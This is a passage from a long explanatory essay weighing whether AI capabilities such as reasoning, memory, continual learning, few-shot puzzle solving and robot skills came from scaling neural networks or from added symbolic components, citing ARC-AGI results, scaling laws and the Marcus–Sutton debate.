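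DeepSeek's researchers still chose the problems, the checking program and the instruction to reason before answering. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning when training the main release, R1.

### Did the training create the skill?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 Base wrote "Aha" and "wait" in answers to mathematics questions before this training. R1-Zero, the model the training produced, used such phrases more often, but the answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) also traces "wait" in reasoning models to earlier stages of training. The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement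 learning taught the model a new skill.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made a more general case. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a model that is right with probability p, the chance of solving a problem in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts. Models did better after reinforcement learning than before it when they had a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

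Lucky guesses do not explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one correct line of reasoning for most of those problems. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. But they studied fairly small models and suggested that training on a larger scale might produce new abilities.

Other experiments have found such abilities under some conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into chains of reasoning that the original model did not produce. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had not seen such examples did not improve, even though they could do each part separately. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic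 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the question open. About a third of the mathematics and coding studies it cites report that training expanded the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

The difference between creating a skill and bringing it out is less clear in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 200-step plan less than once in 28,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. One could say that the less accurate model already had the ability, but nobody could use it. Whether training created the skill or brought it out matters little for the requirement lists, because in either case backtracking and self-checking became reliable through targeted training and nobody programmed them.

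### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check the results, and in late 2026 it gave the best evidence of how far deliberation had come. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

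On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on certain infinite-dimensional spaces maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, much as a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

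OpenAI's models had proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. It is hard to see such work as matching patterns from the training text, which was the usual explanation for GPT-4's results on Blocksworld.

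Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step, so the proof did not test deliberation by a network alone. Success in mathematics also doesn't carry over evenly to other subjects. In *BrainBench*, extra reasoning helped only a little with everyday questions.

### Knowing what one knows

Laird and Wray's requirement R8 was knowledge about one's own knowledge and thinking. One way to test for it is to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives each of a set of answers an 80% probability of being right, about 80% of them should be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models came close to this on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also learn to predict whether they would know an answer, but the predictions were less reliable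 on new kinds of task.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions before it was trained to be an assistant, but matched it much less closely afterwards. General training had produced this kind of self-knowledge, which the later training damaged.

Recognising that a problem has no solution is a harder test. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could achieve them. o1-preview identified 27% of them as impossible, which earlier models almost never did. For 54% it produced a full plan that could not work, and for the rest it gave an empty plan without explanation. When the names in the problems were random strings, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. These figures are more than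 two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Reasoning models can also judge, to some extent, how much thought a problem needs. DeepSeek-R1 writes more on hard problems than on easy ones, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some simple questions. There is less evidence that models know how they think. Claude wrongly described how it had added 36 and 59, though its answer was right. Models therefore gained a rough sense of what they know from general training, but their knowledge of their own thinking is still weak.

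## What became of memory, lifelong learning and physical skill?

Only learning and a lasting store of knowledge appeared on all five of the architecture researchers' lists. Language models gained an enormous store of facts from general training, but using a model does not change its weights. A model that works out how a company organises its accounts on Monday has to work it out again on Tuesday unless someone gives it a record. Soar, by contrast, stores a new rule whenever it resolves an impasse. Laird and Wray required this kind of learning in R11, incremental learning during operation. The simplest way to give a network the same ability would be to train it a little more after every experience, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier.

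### Why new learning overwrites old

Suppose a tiny network has to judge whether a bird can fly, using two inputs:

score = w₁ × wings + w₂ × light

Both weights start at 0. A sparrow has wings and is light, so both inputs are 1, and the correct score is 1. Training raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5. Then the network trains on penguins, which have wings but are heavy, so the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct score is 0. As in Marcus's copying network, a weight changes only when its input is active. Training therefore lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network now scores penguins correctly, but training on them has lowered its score for sparrows from 1 to 0.5.

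If training had alternated between the two birds, the weights would have settled at 0 for wings and 1 for lightness, which gives the correct score for both. The network could store both facts and lost one only because it was trained on them one after the other.

This is the catastrophic interference for which Anderson and Lebiere criticized connectionist networks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a network the single-digit sums that include a 1, then the sums that include a 2. After one round of practice on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set correctly. A child taught in the same order would not forget 1 + 4 when they started learning 2 + 4.

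The shared weights that cause the damage also let a network generalise, as the past-tense network did from regular verbs to some exceptions. A network that kept each fact in separate weights would forget nothing, but learning one fact would never help with another.

Language models mostly avoid the problem during training because their developers mix all kinds of text together. To train a model on something new later, developers can mix the new material with samples of the old, which takes more computation than training on the new material alone. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that the brain does something similar with two memory systems. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from the mixture. Their argument is one of the better ones for the component claim because it explains why a single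 learning system would struggle, but it gives no reason to think that people must design the second system by hand.

### Learning that ends with the prompt

In-context learning causes no interference, because it doesn't change the model's weights. For Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, researchers gave the model a grammar manual and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. But because the weights stayed the same, the model would translate no better than before in a new conversation without those materials.

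A language model's context works like working memory in Soar or ACT-R, only much larger. Some models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, but a child can hear that many words in a few months. GPT-5 has nothing more permanent than its context, which is why it got 0% for storing long-term memories in a 2025 assessment by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati (2025) analyses the assessment's scores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*.

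### Notes, logs and kept reasoning

Developers have mostly dealt with this by storing information outside the network. Some of the best measurements of how much this helps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a player that forgets what it learned on the first level will probably fail on the last. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. To get 100%, a system must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

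The foundation tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that play can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the first pair of scores below, both for the same model at the same level of effort. The other two pairs come from Faisal's report on the December results, *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

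| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra also cost less than half as much to run when the software kept its reasoning ($18,817 against $40,705), because it didn't have to work things out again and finished the games in fewer moves. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the software kept its reasoning.

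The models' weights were identical in both set-ups, so much of what had looked like an inability to learn new games was forgetting. The models were also poor at taking notes, perhaps because a player has to decide what to write down before it is clear what will matter. Claude Fable 5.2 did best in the standard set-up, scoring 81.2% with notes alone.

One way around the difficulty is to keep everything. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first place in the paper contest, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. Other systems organise their notes more strictly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. These files remain available when the context fills up and the agent has to start a new one. Using an open model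 made to fit on a single graphics card, and no training on the test games, the agents reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write a program to predict how a game behaves. Their software, called Schema, checks the program's predictions against the game's recorded history and then uses the program to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. When a game scored below 80, Schema replayed it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which may account for part of the gain.

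Tools and scaffolds therefore supply memory for particular events from outside the model. The store of notes resembles declarative memory in ACT-R, which the system also writes to and searches. The notes have two limits that these tests do not measure. ARC-AGI-3 checks what a model remembers within a game, not whether lessons from one game help with another a month later. Notes can also hold only what a model can put into words or code. A violinist's notes may help with a difficult passage, but rereading them would not replace practice.

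### Changing the weights after release

Practice of that kind means changing a model's weights. Developers do this when they train a new version on more recent data, and the changes last. But this learning happens between versions, and it may not draw on a particular user's experience.

Some researchers instead train the network briefly while it is in use. This method, called test-time training, was the main advance in the 2024 ARC Prize, where it scored 53.5% on an earlier set of puzzles. A typical system takes the few solved examples in a puzzle, makes more by rotating them or changing their colours, and trains on the enlarged set before answering. It then usually restores the original weights before the next puzzle, which avoids interference but also prevents the network from accumulating what it learns.

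Forgetting becomes a problem again when a model keeps the changes made by new training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own study material about it and train on both. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

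Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field went wrong by separating learning from use. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the term "continual learning" because, he says, "all learning is continual". Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn throughout their lives. They argue that because the world is far more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant revision. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation.

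Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues presented evidence for the algorithm in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, the network gradually lost its ability to learn. Its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Part of the reason is that training starts from small random weights, which can develop in many directions, whereas after long training many units no longer respond usefully to anything.

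Continual backpropagation keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's activity and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit that is rarely active, or has little effect on the next layer, gets a low value of u. Every so often the algorithm replaces one of the least useful units with a new one. Its incoming weights are random, so it can learn something new, and its outgoing weights are 0, so it does not affect the network's output at first. With this change, the network seemed able to keep learning indefinitely.

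The experiment measured accuracy only on the latest pair, so the result is good evidence about learning new things but not about remembering old ones. The algorithm might speed up forgetting, since a unit that matters only for an old task will look useless while the network learns other tasks. Sutton may be right that a cure exists, but this experiment does not demonstrate one.

The methods compare with R11 as follows:

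| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Does it meet R11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The input | Until the conversation ends | No, it substitutes for it |
| Notes and searchable logs | Files outside the network | As long as someone keeps the files | Only for what a model can write down |
| Periodic retraining | The weights | Permanently | No, because the learning does not happen during operation |
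| Test-time training | The weights | Usually for one task | No, because nothing accumulates |
| Continual backpropagation | The weights | Until later learning overwrites it | Yes, in small experiments, but without a guarantee that old abilities survive |

Lasting learning in the network itself is still weak. The older architectures have their clearest advantage here, because Soar, for example, can add a rule without disturbing the others. But what Soar learns this way is narrow, and nobody has shown how to get the breadth of a language model by adding rules one at a time.

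### A child's hundred million words

Laird and Wray did not specify in their list how much experience a system may use, but Lake and colleagues thought learning quickly from little data was central to human intelligence. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by their early teens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 times as many.

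Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, many of them from speech and children's books. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reports that on the challenge's tests of grammar and fairly simple language understanding, the winning entries did better than some models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a modified version of BERT, a small network that learns by filling in missing words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.

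The challenge therefore showed that a network can learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. This weakens the reply that language models are irrelevant to Chomsky's arguments because they are trained on so much text. The comparison still favours the networks, because they went over the same text many times. In the second year's contest, entries that used more computation generally did better. That contest also let teams combine text with pictures, since children learn language while looking at the world, but no entry that did so beat the organisers' baseline models.

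Grammar is only a small part of what large models learn from their data. No model in the challenge could discuss history or write useful programs after training on 100 million words, whereas a thirteen-year-old can discuss history and learn to program. Models are still weak at learning broadly from as little data as a child receives.

### Three generations of puzzles

A trained model can nevertheless learn a new task from very few examples, and the ARC-AGI tests measure how well it does so. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. An easy puzzle might require filling in the hole in every closed shape. The puzzles assume only simple ideas about objects, geometry,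 physics and goals. Chollet took these ideas from Spelke's work on infants, which Marcus had also used for his list of ten.

The second version keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with half a minute in the first version. The third version replaced the puzzles with the games described above.

| Version | Early result | Later result |
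|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.51% (best leading model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning kept, December 2026) |

AI systems beat each version of ARC-AGI faster than the one before. In early December 2025, the best commercial model with a verified score had 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025), and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers had 54%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, using a system that ran offline, and three other teams passed 85%.

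Scaling up training on text did not achieve this by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 language models without reasoning training did badly even on the first version. The breakthrough came with reasoning models and with systems that adapt during the test. Some of the training also targeted these puzzles specifically. The team that won in 2025 trained on artificial ones it had generated, much as Roitblat had imagined, though with a computer in place of paid labellers. Large commercial models also show signs of familiarity with the test. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, yet Gemini 3, while reasoning about one of them, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the test's own colour code and was not in the prompt. The model could have picked up the code from public copies of the puzzles, so this is not evidence of deliberate training on the test.

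Small networks give a better idea of what is possible with little data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learns from no text, only from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than double the 2020 winner's score on the private ones, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Neither network could do anything except these puzzles.

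The games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to the video-game scenario that Adams and colleagues proposed in 2012. They are easier than the proposed games in some ways, because they have no sound, wait for the player to move, and use a simple grid display, so they require little perception and no quick reflexes. But they are also harder in some ways, because their designers avoided familiar symbols and conventions, such as green for "go".

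GPT-6 Astra learned these games faster than people did, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. When Lake and colleagues wrote about Frostbite, people learned much faster than machines, which Lake and colleagues attributed to people's rich starting point. Astra's results support their view that a starting point is needed, and show that earlier training can provide it. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand and used it to plan. Chollet and Marcus would both have expected symbols to be useful here, but Astra devised these itself.

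The ability to learn new tasks from a few examples therefore arose with targeted training, and external memory helped a good deal in the longer games.

### Household robots and driving

LeCun often illustrates what AI lacks with two examples. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without special training, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. No robot could do those chores, he argued, and no car could learn to drive as quickly. He was claiming both that machines lacked abilities people have and that they needed more practice than people do. By late 2026 the first claim had weakened considerably more than the second.

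Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist whose list of household challenges lasted only months. He had expected tasks such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence got robots to do them using cameras alone. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a network learns from the recordings. Nobody programs the movements, but this is clearly targeted training, and it uses far more demonstrations of one chore than a ten-year-old needs.

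Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid robot's whole body and adapt to a new machine within hours. It was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Household chores also require high reliability because each involves many actions. If clearing a table took 20 actions, each with a 96% chance of success, a robot that could not recover from a mistake would finish the job only 44% of the time.

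General-purpose language models can also operate robots. Researchers at Anthropic found that newer models were much better than older ones at turning what they saw into suitable actions. The models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they gave orders to a separate controller that was already trained to move. The model might decide to fetch a cup, for example, while the controller works out how to bend the elbow. This gives the component claim some support, since a language model did better with a separate network for movement than alone. One practical reason is speed. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that language models pause to think between commands, which is too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. But the controller also learned its skill, and people designed only the connection between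 the two networks.

Waymo announced in 2025 that its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Cars can therefore drive themselves, at least in the cities where Waymo operates, but they needed more practice than a teenager, who can learn in 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. The teenager, however, has already spent 17 years watching how people and objects move. A model trained on video might one day bring similar experience to driving.

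Robots have learned particular physical skills through targeted training. They are still weak at the broader ability that the 2012 roadmap's coffee test requires, which is to walk into an unfamiliar house and do an ordinary job there without a person first showing them how.

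## Was it scaling, or did engineers put the components back?

Training produced most of the capacities on the lists, but engineers also connected networks to stored notes, search programs, code interpreters and proof checkers. People who credit scaling and people who favour hybrid systems can therefore cite the same record. Choosing between their explanations requires separating the effect of a better network from the effect of the software around it, and deciding whether that software matches what the lists described.

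### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay published the year before GPT-3. Sutton argued that AI researchers kept making the same mistake of building human knowledge of a task into their systems. This is the obvious way to improve a system during a single project, when computing power hardly changes. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton named two such general methods, search and learning.

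Sutton gave examples from four fields. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, starting with a DARPA competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes. He concluded that designers should not build in even basic ideas about space, objects or symmetry, which Marcus had put on his list of ten. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

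Sutton picked these examples himself and did not look for cases in which built-in knowledge lasted. His own essay contains one, since he acknowledged that vision networks still used convolution. A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *A Better Lesson* that making a network learn what convolution provides would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. He was wrong about that, because the Vision Transformer later needed less computation than a convolutional network at large scale. His other objection has held up better. People design the networks and assemble the training data, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

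### A curve that kept going

*The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the idea. The strong version is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on that data. The weak version, which the essay attributes to DeepMind in 2020, is that scaling makes each module of a mind powerful only after researchers have invented the right algorithm for it, so someone who holds this version still accepts the component claim.

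The main evidence for the strong version was a measure called loss. For each token in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average −ln p over the whole text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data and computation. The curve for computation that OpenAI published with GPT-3 is

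L = 2.57 / C^0.048

C is the computation used in training, in units of a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives a loss of 1.73, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 18%. A model trained with a thousand times as much computation should reach a loss of 1.24, equivalent to a probability of 29%. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%.

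Even small improvements in loss like these can mean that a model has gained a whole ability. In the essay's example, a model that always uses the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses at random between "he" and "she". To reduce the loss by the last fractions of a bit, a model has to get details right, such as whether a character is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer.

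The curve does not show at what loss each ability will appear, and the essay's author knew of nobody who had predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear. In *Two years later*, his 2024 review of his own predictions, Marcus repeats a related objection, that Kaplan's group measured the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension. He was right that the curve alone proves nothing about comprehension. But GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 and did much better on the original Winograd sentences, without training aimed at them, which is about as close as the record comes to isolating the effect of scale.

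### Why steady progress can look sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at that size.

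Part of the explanation may be simple multiplication. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Each step right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, large improvements on individual steps can barely change the score. On ten-step problems, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 70% raises its score from about 0.1% to 3%, while going from 70% to 90% raises it from about 3% to 35%.

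Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how tests are scored. They took arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models of different sizes and counted how many symbols in each answer needed correcting, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. Scored this way, the models improved steadily with size. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for coming close. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they could also make abilities seem to emerge in small image networks.

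The choice of score does not explain every jump in performance. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain threshold, even with scores that change gradually. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that apparent emergence faded as they trained models more on the kind of question in the test, so some small models had lacked familiarity with the task rather than the ability to do it.

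People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless. A jump in the share of fully correct answers is therefore a real change in what a system can do, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. But a score near zero is poor evidence that a system lacks a component on the requirement lists. A network that gets each step right 70% of the time can succeed without a new component if it makes fewer of the errors it already makes.

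### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus thinks that something other than scale made the difference. His 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that more data and computation would not be enough for general intelligence and proposed hybrids as a possible way forward. When he graded the article two years later, he conceded that scaling had "undeniably helped" but thought it had solved none of the problems he had raised. He was right that language models still made facts up. Some of his other grades were too generous, such as his claim that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. A few months later, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", which did not happen.

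His positive argument has held up better. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, observed that AI companies had begun to do what he recommended without admitting it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could write Python programs and run them in an interpreter, which is a symbolic system. When asked to make a crossword grid, a version of ChatGPT that apparently did not use the interpreter gave one answer as "REACT" when the letters in the grid spelled "RCRCT". With code, o3 quickly produced correct grids. Marcus also cited results from xAI's Grok 4 model on a test of very hard academic questions, where extra training computation brought smaller and smaller gains but tools raised the score considerably. Those tools included internet search as well as Python, so part of the improvement probably came from looking things up.

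In April 2026 Marcus found a stronger example in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude, after its source code leaked. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a central section of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, many of them if-then rules that the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised. Marcus concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is a hybrid. In September ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra described the rules of unfamiliar games in a symbolic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, though he added that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

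Marcus uses a broad definition, on which any neural network that runs code is part of a hybrid system. By that definition hybrids have won, since most leading AI products can run code. But the definition covers both Claude Code, whose if-then rules were designed by people, and Astra, which devised its own shorthand. In 2020 Marcus said that waiting for structured models of the world to emerge from ever more text was like waiting for a miracle. Astra learned from more than text, including training in reasoning, but nobody built its symbolic models by hand. The result supports his view that such models are useful but weakens his case for designing them.

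Marcus had begun to count learned symbols in his favour some years earlier. When LeCun became open to the idea that AI needs symbol manipulation, "learned or otherwise", Marcus called this a "monumental concession" in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. But LeCun had conceded only on whether minds need symbols, and not on whether people must build them in, which was the question that had divided the two men in 2017.

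Many AI researchers share Marcus's doubt that neural networks are enough. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that when a leading association of AI researchers asked its members early in 2025 whether neural networks alone could match human intelligence, the vast majority said no. They answered before the results of 2026. Sutton, however, says in the same article that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

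### Soar's layout around a language model

Language agents resemble the older architectures in more than their use of code interpreters. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and two colleagues, describes such agents in terms borrowed from Soar. An agent has a working memory for the current situation and up to three long-term stores, for experiences, facts and skills. It can act on the outside world, or act internally by reasoning, retrieving memories or storing new ones. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

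The researchers also compare the language model itself to a set of if-then rules. Like a rule, it responds to what is in working memory. But it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it learned these probabilities from data. One trained network therefore functions as a vast number of rules that nobody could have written by hand.

Existing agents fit the scheme fairly well. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working programs in a library and reuses them, so the library serves as a memory for skills. Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird took a similar approach in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025). They identified designs that recur across older architectures, then looked for them in language agents. The cycle of observing, deciding and acting was already common in language agents. Other patterns, such as an explicit step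 for reconsidering an earlier commitment, had received much less attention, and they suggested that such gaps show where agents need work.

That is good evidence that the architecture researchers understood what an agent must do over a long task. It is weaker evidence for their particular components, because almost any program that acts repeatedly has to store information and choose what to do next, and because some of the builders knew the older work and borrowed from it. The loop also doesn't have to be symbolic. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the "refinement loop", in which a system revises its solution to a puzzle in response to feedback, as the main theme of that year's contest. Some entrants used the loop to rewrite programs, while others used it to adjust the weights of networks with as few as 7 million parameters.

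### The same network with and without help

The cleanest way to measure what the surrounding software contributes is to keep the network fixed and change only the software. Several experiments did this:

| Task | Network | Without help | With help | What was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% | Storage for its earlier reasoning |
| Beliefs nested four deep | GPT-6 Sol | 42% | 76% | A program that tracks who knows what |
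| Predicting outcomes from realistic pictures | Gemini 4 Argon | 87.3% | 93.3% | Running code to measure the picture |
| Chess against other programs | Leela's better network | Rated 2418 | Rated 2858 | Tree search |

The added help raised the score every time, so nobody can attribute the results of complete systems to the network alone. But only the program for tracking beliefs was designed for a particular capacity. The storage for Astra's reasoning contains no rules about games. ARC Prize found that with this storage the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, including the one with no extended reasoning. With notes alone, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning therefore mattered more than giving it more reasoning time.

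Both sides claim tree search, so it does not help decide between them. Marcus counts it as classical symbolic AI, and Sutton counts it as one of the two general methods that benefit from more computation. Both can therefore count AlphaZero, which combined search with learning, as a success.

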